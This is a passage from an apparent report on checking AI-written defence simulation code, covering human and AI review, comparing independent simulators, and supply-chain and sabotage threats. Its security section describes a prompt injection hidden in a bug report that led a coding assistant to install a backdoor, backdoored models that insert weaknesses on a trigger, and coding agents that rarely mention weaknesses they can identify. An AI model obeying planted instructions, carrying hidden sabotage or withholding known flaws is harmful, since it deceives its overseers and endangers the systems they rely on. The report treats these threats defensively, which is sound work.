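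A team's rejection rate alone does not show whether it catches faulty code. Suppose an AI writes 100 functions and 20 are faulty. A skilled team rejects 70 functions, including all 20 faulty ones, and keeps 30 sound ones. A careless team also rejects 70, but at random. On average it rejects 14 of the faulty functions and keeps 6, so a fifth of the functions it keeps are faulty.

Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, told the same outlet that he likes rejection rate as a metric because accepting everything would produce "some ugly code". He is right that a rate near zero is a warning sign. But to learn how good its reviewers are, the ministry would do better to plant a few known faults in a copy of the adjudication code and count how many they find. Reviewers who find six of ten are doing about as well as the median in Boehm and Basili's studies,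 although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

A high rejection rate also means more reading. If the ministry rejected 70 per cent of the adjudication code it received, its reviewers would have to read 10,000 lines to accept 3,000, which would take 33 hours instead of ten.

### Which functions to read

The table compares four ways to use a reader's time, assuming that a reader who reaches the faulty function has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the fault.

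| What the reader covers | Lines | Hours | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 functions | 60,000 | 200 | 60% |
| A random sample of 300 functions | 6,000 | 20 | 6% |
| All 150 adjudication functions | 3,000 | 10 | 60% |
| Event logs and results | None | Varies | Depends on what the log records |

The random sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including the faulty function, so its chance of finding the fault is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Reading the adjudication functions takes half as long and is ten times as likely to find the fault. It is also as likely to find it as reading everything, because this fault is in the adjudication code. The ministry would not know that in advance, and reading only the adjudication functions has no chance of finding a fault in the other 2,850 functions.

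A random sample is better for estimating how common faults are. A reader who has a 6 per cent chance of finding any particular faulty function will probably find at least one if there are many. If the reader finds none, the ministry can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 50 of the 3,000 functions are faulty, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. This helps the ministry judge the general quality of the AI's work, but it doesn't rule out a single fault, which is enough to reverse the decision about the batteries.

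To check how well it sorted the code, the ministry could take a smaller random sample, 100 of the other 2,850 functions, and ask a programmer whether any of them can affect the count of leakers. This is easier to answer than whether they contain a fault. If even one or two can affect the count, the list of critical functions is probably missing dozens more. Reading 100 functions would take less than seven hours.

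Reviewers could spend any remaining time on the most complicated functions. In the studies that Boehm and Basili reviewed, about 80 per cent of defects came from 20 per cent of the modules, and about half the modules had none. Signs that a module was likely to have defects included its size, its complexity and close links to other modules. Those studies long predate AI-written code, which may have defects in different places, but complicated code is still harder to check.

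A second person could also read the adjudication functions. If each reader has a 40 per cent chance of missing the fault, independently of the other, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the chance of finding it rises to 84 per cent. The two readings take 20 hours in total, the same as the random sample of 300. But two programmers with similar training may well overlook the same line. Pairing a programmer with an air-defence specialist and giving them different questions would be better.

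### Reading the results instead of the code

A person can also examine what the program does and look at the code only when something seems wrong. Chretien found the straight supply lines and the ghost trucks in his wargame by questioning outcomes that looked odd.

He was unusually well placed to do it because he had designed the original board game, so he knew what each rule was for and what a believable campaign looked like. Some of the odd results were correct. A few decisions by the simulated commanders looked irrational even to him until he understood the supply problems behind them. Someone who knew the game less well might have tried to fix the code at that point and introduced a fault.

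The method also depends on a fault producing an odd result. An air-defence specialist who saw 12.0 leakers with four batteries and 12.0 with six might well ask why the extra batteries made no difference. Suppose instead that the code halved the hit probability of every shot after the first. The program would report about 9.5 leakers with four batteries and 6.7 with six. Everyone expects extra batteries to help, so nobody would have a reason to look further. But the program would show the extra batteries stopping 2.8 more missiles per attack, when the correct figure is 4.4.

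Faults are especially easy to miss in averages. Feldkamp and colleagues give the example of a forest-fire simulation that burns about the right number of trees but spreads the fire in the wrong direction, which would send firefighters who relied on it to the wrong place. To catch errors like this, someone has to look at individual events.

For the air base, that means a log with one line for every shot. The faulty program might produce this:

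| Missile | Shot | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.83 | Miss |
| 7 | 2 | 0.83 | Miss |
| 8 | 1 | 0.41 | Hit |
| 8 | 2 | 0.41 | Hit |

The repeated numbers reveal the fault, and the specialist can see them without knowing any Python. If the log left out the random numbers, the fault would be harder to notice but still visible, because two shots at the same missile would always have the same result. In a correct simulation of a four-battery attack, 24 missiles face two shots, and each of these missiles has a 42 per cent chance of one hit and one miss. The chance that none of the 24 has a mixed result is less than one in 400,000. A log that recorded only whether each missile survived would show almost no sign of the fault.

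The specialist still has to compare the shots at each missile. This step is easy to forget when the log has 64 lines and impractical when it has 64,000. The AI probably wrote the logging code too, and if that code drew a new random number just to print it, the log would look right while the simulation stayed wrong. A person should therefore also read the few lines that write the log.

Experts in other fields also tend to judge results without opening the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One AI reviewer had raised a problem in a paper's code that, if real, would make the core data wrong. The scientist assessing that review said a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find it. Another said that regularly checking code would take too much time.

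### Who will still be able to read it

All these plans depend on the ministry having people who can read simulation code and recognise a wrong result. Heavy use of AI may make such people scarcer. Feldkamp and colleagues describe a comparison of novices and experts who used an AI assistant for NetLogo, a language for agent-based models. The experts copied selected parts of the AI's code and did at least some of the debugging themselves, while the novices tended to copy whole programs and rely on the AI to debug them.

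A novice who works this way gets a running simulation but little practice in finding out why one is wrong. Feldkamp and colleagues warn that expertise may erode as AI replaces hands-on experience. They also note that beginners can experiment with working models much earlier, which may help them understand the ideas. For checking, however, the missing practice matters more than this benefit.

Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding, code reading and debugging, without saving significant time on average. These were short-term effects on people learning something new, so they do not show that experienced analysts lose skills over several years. They still matter for future reviews, because ministries recruit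 their future reviewers from people who are learning now.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether developers understand what they have approved. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice, without help from AI. If they cannot, any release that depends on the work must wait until they can. The proposal is for companies that build advanced AI, and nobody has tried it yet.

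It would be easy to adapt to the air base. An auditor could choose the function that decides shots and ask its developer what happens when a second interceptor is fired at a missile. The developer would have to trace the loop to answer, and might find the fault while explaining the code.

Random selection works well for these audits because they are meant to detect a widespread problem. If the developers could not explain a quarter of their code, nine random audits would have a better than 90 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If they could not explain 5 per cent of it, the ministry would need 45 audits for the same chance.

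### How far to rely on reading

*The End of Code Review* (2026) calls the combination of AI coding and human review "a dead end". It argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks correct and passes its tests, and because careful reading takes more effort than they can spare. It also argues that as AI writes code faster, more code waits for review and review becomes a formality. It proposes having a separate AI agent review the code, and involving people only when that agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk.

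Reviewers in open-source projects write fewer comments per line than they did two years ago, and most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues say they cannot keep up. If the ministry asked one engineer to approve all 60,000 lines, the engineer would probably sign off without reading much of the code.

The argument is weaker for the adjudication code. These functions produce the number on which the purchase depends, so they would exceed any sensible risk threshold, and people would read them even under the paper's own proposal. The work is also manageable, since the first reading takes about ten hours, spread over several days in pieces of about 200 lines. If the AI changed a tenth of that code each week, reading the changes would take an hour a week. The ministry can keep the task small by requiring the developers to keep the adjudication code in separate files and to change it only for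 a stated reason.

Reading all of this part has benefits that tests lack. Suppose the program wastes interceptors on missiles that will miss the base, and the specification does not cover this case. No test based on the specification would fail, but an air-defence specialist who read the code with a programmer would probably object. Someone who has read the code is also better prepared to question an odd result later. If they give the approval that American rules require for critical functions, they will have some idea of what they are approving.

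Reading is still a poor main safeguard against the misplaced draw. At the assumed rate, a single careful reader misses it four times in ten. The test that fires two interceptors at one missile 1,000 times catches it almost every time, takes seconds, and can run again after every change. A reader's approval applies only to the version they read. If a reader has to stop and work out whether a line is right, that line is worth testing, even if it turns out to be correct.

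## Using a second AI to check the first

An AI reviewer can read all 60,000 lines of the air-base simulator after every change, which a human reader cannot do. A second AI could also write its own simulator from the same specification, and the ministry could compare the two programs' answers. Both methods depend on the second AI not making the same mistakes as the first.

### An AI reviewer that reads everything

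AI agents find few of the bugs in a large program when simply asked to look for them. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source programs had fixed over 18 months, using the code from before the fixes. Agents given a whole program at once found under 1 per cent of the bugs. The researchers then split each program into small groups of files and had a new session of the agent read each group, along with a description of the project and extracts from related functions. This raised the share found roughly tenfold, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8 per cent.

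The best run cost $1,185 for all 20 programs, or about $59 each, and produced about 414 reports per program. The programs averaged 57,000 lines, so the air-base simulator would probably cost about as much to review. AI judges, whose verdicts the researchers compared with a person's, rated about 85 per cent of a sample of reports as valid, though most described bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. At five minutes a report, someone at the ministry would need about 35 hours to read 414 reports. It would be better to have another agent try to reproduce each problem before anyone reads the report, and to start with reports about functions that can affect the number of leakers.

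AI reviewers do much better on one small change at a time. In Yang and colleagues' collection of known bugs, half the changes had fewer than about 190 lines. The five most serious comments from the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs, compared with 47.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Agents did up to 25.5 per cent worse on private code from a large company, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project. They are likely to have the same problem with a defence simulator.

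An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, found that 78 per cent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but that it caught 8.1 per cent of known defects. The best agents in that study, which used older OpenAI models, caught about a third. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1 per cent of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but gives no figure for missed defects. It says a review typically costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes.

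Developers of these tools also have a reason to keep false alarms low, even if that means missing more faults. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they accepted missing more faults because programmers stop using tools that raise too many false alarms. For the adjudication code, the ministry should tell the reviewer to report every possible fault, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed fault could reverse the purchasing decision.

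The reviewer also needs the specification and, preferably, a copy of the code with the comments removed. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes trusted misleading comments and descriptions. If the AI that wrote the simulator had put "independent draw for each shot" above the misplaced line, a reviewer might have accepted the comment without tracing the loop.

### What two reviewers miss together

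Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 per cent.

But some faults are harder to see than others, and the second reviewer may miss 60 per cent of the faults that the first missed. The share is then

0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12 per cent.

The second reviewer still misses 20 per cent of faults overall, because it misses only 10 per cent of those the first one caught. If the adjudication code contained 150 defects, both reviewers would miss 18, instead of the 6 expected if their misses were independent. Their separate scores would be the same in both cases, so the ministry has to plant known faults and count how many both reviewers miss.

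The best agent tested by Yang and colleagues missed about 20 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and about 36 per cent of those that people discovered only after merging the code. These figures suggest that an AI is more likely to miss a bug that people also missed, but still finds most of them. According to its documentation, Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, found 53.6 per cent of a set of bugs that had all passed human review. If a careful reader misses the misplaced draw 40 per cent of the time, and the AI misses 36 per cent of what people miss, both would miss it about 14 per cent of the time.

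Two AI reviewers can also miss many of the same errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. A fresh Claude session found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Neither found the remaining 65, whereas two reviewers with the same scores would have missed about 54 if their misses were unrelated. Pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 still worked better than using Claude twice, which missed 86. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Only a third of the material was code, and a program decided which errors each reviewer had found, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

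### When a model reviews its own code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming problems, then reviewed each other's solutions and their own. The reviewer could not run the code and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
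|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review by a different model helped only when that model was stronger than the one that wrote the code. The weaker model broke 13 correct programs, which is a good reason to let an AI reviewer report problems but not rewrite the code. When Claude reviewed its own work, the cost per problem rose from $0.23 to $0.39 with no overall gain.

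AI judges also tend to favour their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that this bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. For code, tests can provide an independent standard. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares the number of programs a judge approves with the number that pass their tests. A judge that approves more of its own programs than pass is biased towards them. But a judge could approve five faulty programs and reject five sound ones without showing any bias on this measure, so the ministry should also check whether the programs it approved are the ones that passed.

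At OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in code the model had written. The model may favour its own code, or it may have already avoided the bugs it knows how to recognise. A different reviewing model would help in either case.

### Comparing two simulators

In the second procedure, a different AI writes another simulator from the approved specification, without access to the first program or its tests. The ministry then runs both simulators on the same scenarios and investigates every difference. No one has to read the first program, and testers can check its results against the second even when terrain, decoys and reloading make a hand calculation impossible.

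Two correct simulators will give different results by chance if they use different random numbers. The ministry can compare averages over many runs, or give both programs the same random number for each shot at each missile. With shared random numbers, the faulty program gives a different result from a correct one whenever the first shot at a missile misses and the second hits. In a four-battery attack this happens about five times on average, and the chance that it never happens is about one in 290.

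The missiles on which the programs disagree all face two shots, which also helps to locate the fault. The comparison does not show which program is wrong, so someone has to check the specification. Small differences in rounding can also cause disagreements, so the specification should state how close two numbers must be to count as equal.

The ministry could have the second AI write its own versions of only the 150 adjudication functions, rather than all 60,000 lines, and compare their outputs with those of the originals on the same inputs.

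### Versions that fail together

Engineers developed this idea, called N-version programming, for systems that must keep working despite faults. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment that tested whether such versions fail independently.

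The task was a small piece of missile defence, in which a program read radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, without discussing the work, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

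Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

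Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The agents produced 48 versions that passed the 200 tests. When these versions were run on a million cases, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

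Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Versions in different programming languages often contained the same mistake. Of the 146 pairs where the languages differed and both versions had failures, 81 had two versions that failed on exactly the same inputs.

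Even so, taking a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five versions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

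Studies outside programming have found the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but the others often outvoted it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

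The ministry should therefore not settle differences between simulators by vote. If two of three simulators drew one number per missile, the vote would confirm 12.0 leakers. Knight and Leveson describe a better approach, used in a Swedish railway system that ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever their outputs differed. The ministry could likewise withhold the simulation's result until someone has explained the difference.

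### Making the second version more independent

Using a checking model from a different developer seems to help most. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered much more than the programming language, and that changing the prompt made almost no difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models from the same developer shared more errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models will make more independent errors. In the same paper, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, but they were answering multiple-choice questions. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. Models from different companies may also learn from the same public code, including any faults an attacker has planted there.

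Using a different programming language helps somewhat because it rules out faults in a shared library or compiler. It would not prevent an AI from putting a random draw in the wrong loop, a mistake that is possible in almost any language.

A different method of calculation could prevent it. The second version could take the number of shots, n, fired at each missile from the first simulator's log and add up 0.3ⁿ over all the missiles. It would make no random draws, so it could not misplace one. For the four-battery attack it would give 6.96, showing that the faulty simulator's 12.0 was wrong. This works because the defenders fix the allotment before the attack. If they stopped firing at a missile after a hit, the number of shots would depend on the results, and the calculation would be more complicated.

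The specification matters at least as much as the choice of model. Two AIs working from the analyst's vague prompt could misread it in the same way and both get 12.0. An AI working from the approved specification would very probably make a new random draw for each shot, and its program's results would immediately differ from the first program's.

Different people can also write specifications independently. Knight and Leveson mention a project that wrote two formal specifications and checked them against each other before any programming began. In another project, one person wrote the specifications in three different languages, so they were independent only in form. For the air base, two air-defence specialists could each write the interceptor rules and compare them before an AI writes any code.

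If both programs follow the same specification, their agreement is no evidence that the specification is right. Suppose the specification gives each interceptor a 0.7 probability of hitting, but the real probability is 0.5. The expected number of leakers with four batteries would be 24 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.5 = 14, but two correctly written simulators would both give about 6.96. More versions written from the same specification would give the same number, and the ministry would find the error only by comparing the 0.7 with results from test firings.

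## Security: flaws, poisoned tools and deliberate sabotage

A hostile state would benefit if the misplaced draw led the ministry to reject the two extra batteries. The ministry therefore has to consider both that an AI might have written the simulator badly and that someone might want it to be wrong.

The table separates three threats, because a check that works against one may do nothing against another.

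| Threat | What could happen at the air base | Checks that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental weakness in the code | A contractor's scenario file makes the simulator run hidden commands | Attack tests, scanners, automated bug-finding |
| Compromised tool or library | An update to the coding assistant deletes files or alters code | Isolation, fixed versions, component lists |
| Deliberately altered code or AI model | The simulator understates the value of extra batteries, perhaps only in the final study | A second simulator, proofs, provenance records |

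### Accidental weaknesses

A security weakness is a fault that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner does not want, such as reveal a private file. The air-base simulator is less exposed than a website because it runs on an analyst's computer. But it contains weapon performance figures, and it loads scenario files that other organisations may have written. If the loading code is unsafe, the computer could run commands contained in one of those files.

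The BaxBench benchmark has an AI write the server side of a web application, tests whether the application works, and then attacks it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports one set of runs in which an AI that was given no reminder about security wrote 28 applications. Of these, 26 worked, and 17 of the 26 withstood every attack.

Results are worse when an agent has to add a feature to a large existing program. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features that human programmers had originally written with a security weakness. Agents wrote each feature again without being told about the weakness. Luca Compagna of the security company Endor Labs has since run newer models on these tasks. The table combines the original result with those from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and a second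 report, on GPT-6 Astra (Compagna, 2026).

| Model | Working solutions | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Endor Labs left out some unfair tasks and told the agents to follow good security practice. Even so, more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions failed the security tests. The failure rate for ordinary code is probably lower, since every task involves a feature that a person had already got wrong.

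Endor Labs also gave no credit for solutions that a model had apparently memorised from the public fix. With those solutions included, Claude Opus 5 would have scored 46.4 per cent instead of 32.4. The lower figure is a better guide for the air base, because no model can have memorised the right code for a new simulator.

Agents also copy weaknesses from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on filling gaps in real C and C++ programs, varying only whether similar code elsewhere in the program was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91 per cent of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42 per cent when it was not. The average difference across the five agents was about 35 percentage points. A general instruction to follow good security practice reduced the difference but did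 not remove it.

Three of the agents identified the weakness in their own insecure code about 70 per cent of the time when the researchers asked them to review it, but they seldom mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in about 12 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The ministry should therefore order a separate security review, and repair known weaknesses before an agent extends the program. An agent might copy the misplaced draw in the same way, for example when adding code for a new type of interceptor, although Sun and colleagues studied only security weaknesses.

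### What scanners and reviewers catch

A static scanner searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners with real attacks on AI-written code, using 145 tasks from 51 open-source projects. The scanners missed 40 per cent of the working programs that the attacks broke. They also flagged 27 per cent of the working programs that resisted attack, although some of these may have had weaknesses that the attacks did not exploit.

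Between 40 and 50 per cent of all attempts worked but were open to attack, depending on how much of the project the researchers showed the models. Often the project already contained a suitable safeguard, such as a permission check, that the model had not seen. Agents that searched the project themselves found the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36 per cent of attempts. When the researchers gave the models the safeguards and the code an attack would pass through, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 12.6 to 24.8 per cent. The ministry could likewise tell its coding agent which function to use for loading files, instead of leaving the agent to find or invent one.

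People miss many weaknesses too. In *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?*, Markus Sandelin (2026), an AI lead at a NATO agency, describes a study in which thirty professional developers reviewed a web application with seven known weaknesses. On average they found a third of them, and one developer in five found none. Sandelin adds that telling reviewers to look for security problems improved detection eightfold. That improvement can't be measured from the same average, because eight times a third is more than 100%, but the instruction is easy to give.

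A scanner would not find the misplaced draw, because using a random number twice is not a security weakness and scanners have no rule against it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-known test of automated bug-finding is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair weaknesses in open-source C and Java programs without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, calls the August 2025 final the largest evaluation of its kind.

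The organisers planted artificial weaknesses in real software. According to DARPA, the teams found 86 per cent of them and patched 68 per cent, compared with 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* gives the counts as 54 found and 43 patched, in 63 challenges. But another DARPA account says that the organisers planted 70 weaknesses, in 54 million lines of code. Dividing the counts by 70 gives 77 per cent found and 61 per cent patched. These lower percentages are probably the better measure, because the higher ones match the counts divided by the number of challenges.

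These totals combine the work of all the teams, and a ministry that bought one system should expect it to find fewer. The teams also found 18 weaknesses that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for weaknesses of this kind. Each task cost about $152 on average, and a patch took 45 minutes on average. At that price, the ministry could afford to run such a system on the simulator after every major change.

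The result provides little evidence about errors in the simulation itself, because the competition dealt with weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A program that reports 12.0 leakers instead of 6.96 may have no such weaknesses.

### Compromised tools

In July 2025 an attacker got a malicious instruction into the official version of the extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. As Sandelin recounts, the attacker exploited a flaw in the process that builds the product. The instruction was to wipe users' computers and delete their cloud resources. The altered version was available for two days, and the extension had more than 964,000 installations. The instruction did no damage because the attacker had made a syntax error.

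Downloading the assistant from the official source did not protect users, because the official version had been altered. A ministry that waited two weeks before installing updates would have avoided the altered version. Waiting also delays repairs to known weaknesses, so the ministry would need a faster procedure for urgent ones.

An attacker may be able to sabotage code without altering the coding assistant, by hiding instructions in text it reads. Sandelin describes a demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits in which a bug report contained instructions invisible to people. A coding assistant read the report, followed the instructions and installed a backdoor, a hidden way into the program. An agent working on the air-base simulator should therefore not read web pages or messages from outsiders while it has permission to change code.

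Attackers can also insert malicious code through libraries. XZ Utils, a compression library found in almost every Linux system, contained a backdoor planted by an attacker who had made useful contributions to the project for more than two years. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it by accident in March 2024 while testing a database, because some connections were taking half a second too long.

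A newer problem is that AI-written code sometimes relies on a library that doesn't exist. Suppose the code for the air base uses an invented package called "radar-tables". Normally the installation fails and the programmer notices. But anyone can publish to Python's main public package index, so an attacker who guesses the name could publish a malicious package under it. The installation would then succeed, and the attacker's code would run on the analyst's computer. To prevent this, the ministry can let its computers install packages only from an internal store, and have a person check who maintains each package before adding it.

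### Models with hidden behaviour

The AI model itself may be compromised. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that training data can plant behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. They also found that data with little or no visible effect when tested alone could still produce hidden behaviour as part of a larger training set. A supplier that audits each dataset separately could therefore miss the problem.

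Their experiments used small models, and most of the planted behaviour was harmless, such as answering in German. Research that Anthropic published in January 2024 is closer to the ministry's concern. As Sandelin describes it, a model wrote sound code under normal conditions and inserted weaknesses when the stated year changed. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Both studies show that such models are possible, but not that anyone has planted sabotage in a model that defence ministries use.

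A model's code can also get worse without anyone intending it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious weaknesses more often when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. The rate was 19 per cent for neutral requests and about 27 per cent for requests that mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggested the effect might be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

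Whatever the cause, the ministry can use neutral labels such as "Base A" and "Red" in its prompts as a precaution, since the name of the base and the nationality of the attacker make no difference to how the code should work. This also keeps sensitive information out of the prompts.

The ministry has no reliable way to inspect a large model for hidden behaviour, but it can check what the model produces. The finished air-base simulator contains no AI, so a compromised model could affect the result only through the code, which stays the same while people test it. A tool such as GenWar Sim is harder to protect because a language model translates every request while the tool is in use. The model could translate a hundred requests correctly and the next one wrongly, so somebody has to check each scenario file against the planner's request.

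### Why an enemy might choose a simulation

Most attacks on computers aim to steal information, demand money or stop a system working. An attack on the air-base simulator could succeed simply because the ministry believed a wrong number and made a worse decision. Once the code was in place, the enemy would not have to break into a network and the simulator would not have to send any data out, so security staff who watch for intrusions and unusual traffic would see no sign of the attack.

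The change to the code could also be as small as moving one line, the random draw, out of the loop over shots, which would look exactly like an honest mistake. The test with two interceptors catches the fault either way, and the ministry can correct it without first settling whether it was deliberate. Intent matters afterwards, because someone who altered one function on purpose may have altered others.

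An attacker of this kind has to know roughly what the ministry is deciding, which direction of error would help, and how large the error must be to change the decision. Someone on the development team could know this, but someone who had poisoned a general coding model a year earlier almost certainly could not. For this simulator, sabotage by an insider is therefore more plausible than sabotage through a poisoned model, and an ordinary mistake is much more likely than either.

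### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

The misplaced draw affects every missile that faces more than one shot, so a suitable test finds it at once. A saboteur could instead make the code go wrong only under a rare condition, called a trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one out of a billion randomly chosen inputs. The chance that a million random tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

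By the rule of three, it would take about three billion tests to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the trigger. At one test a second, a single computer would need 95 years to run them.

But the sabotage is useless to the enemy unless the trigger occurs in the runs the ministry relies on. The ministry knows those runs in advance, or at least has a record of them. The study consists of 1,000 attacks with four batteries and 1,000 with six, each with particular settings and random numbers. The ministry can run a second, independently written simulator on the same attacks and compare the results shot by shot. If the comparison covers all the attacks in the study, it doesn't matter how rare the trigger is among all possible inputs.

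The trigger might depend on something outside the scenario, such as the date or the computer. The official figures should therefore come from the same runs that the ministry compares, not from a set made later on a different machine. Analysts can also repeat some runs with the same random seed but with the computer's clock set to another year. The results should not change.

Two automated checks take little effort. Adjudication code does not need to read the date, the computer's name or the network, so one tool can list every place where it does. Another can record which lines run during testing and during the study, and a person needs to read any that run only in the study. This second check would not reveal sabotage that shares its lines with ordinary code.

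A proof that every shot gets a fresh random draw is stronger than any of these checks for that one property, because it covers every input, including the trigger input.

### Isolating the work

Isolation is the first defence to set up because it limits the damage from threats nobody has noticed yet. The coding agent and the simulator should each run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network connection, no passwords and no access to files they don't need. If the Amazon Q instruction had worked, an assistant in a sandbox could have wiped only what was inside it.

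Agents try to use a network when they have a reason to. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its runs, but failed every time because the researchers had disabled network access. The attempts were not malicious, but an agent at the ministry that fetched code from the internet would bring in unapproved material.

An AI model that runs on a supplier's computers needs a network connection. The ministry can allow that connection and block all others, or it can host the model on its own network, as the naval developers at Dahlgren do. American rules bar non-public defence code from AI services outside the defence department's own systems.

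DoW's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for American defence software teams, ranks what an agent may do from level 0, giving advice, to level 5, releasing software by itself. At level 3, the agent can run commands in a sandbox, but the team must first define its limits and a way to undo its changes. For work above the lowest sensitivity level, the guide recommends starting at levels 0 and 1, where a person applies every change by hand. That would be very slow for 60,000 lines. The ministry could require it only for the 150 adjudication functions and let the agent work in a sandbox on the rest.

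The guide also warns that the files containing an agent's instructions are a target for attack. Anyone who can edit those files can change all the code the agent writes afterwards, so the ministry should control access to them as strictly as access to the adjudication code.

Isolation does not make the result correct. The faulty simulator would report 12.0 leakers in a perfectly sealed room.

### Fixing versions and comparing builds

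The next step is to pin the dependencies, which means recording the exact version of every library and installing no other. The record should include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. The ministry should pin the coding assistant and the AI model too, where the supplier allows it.

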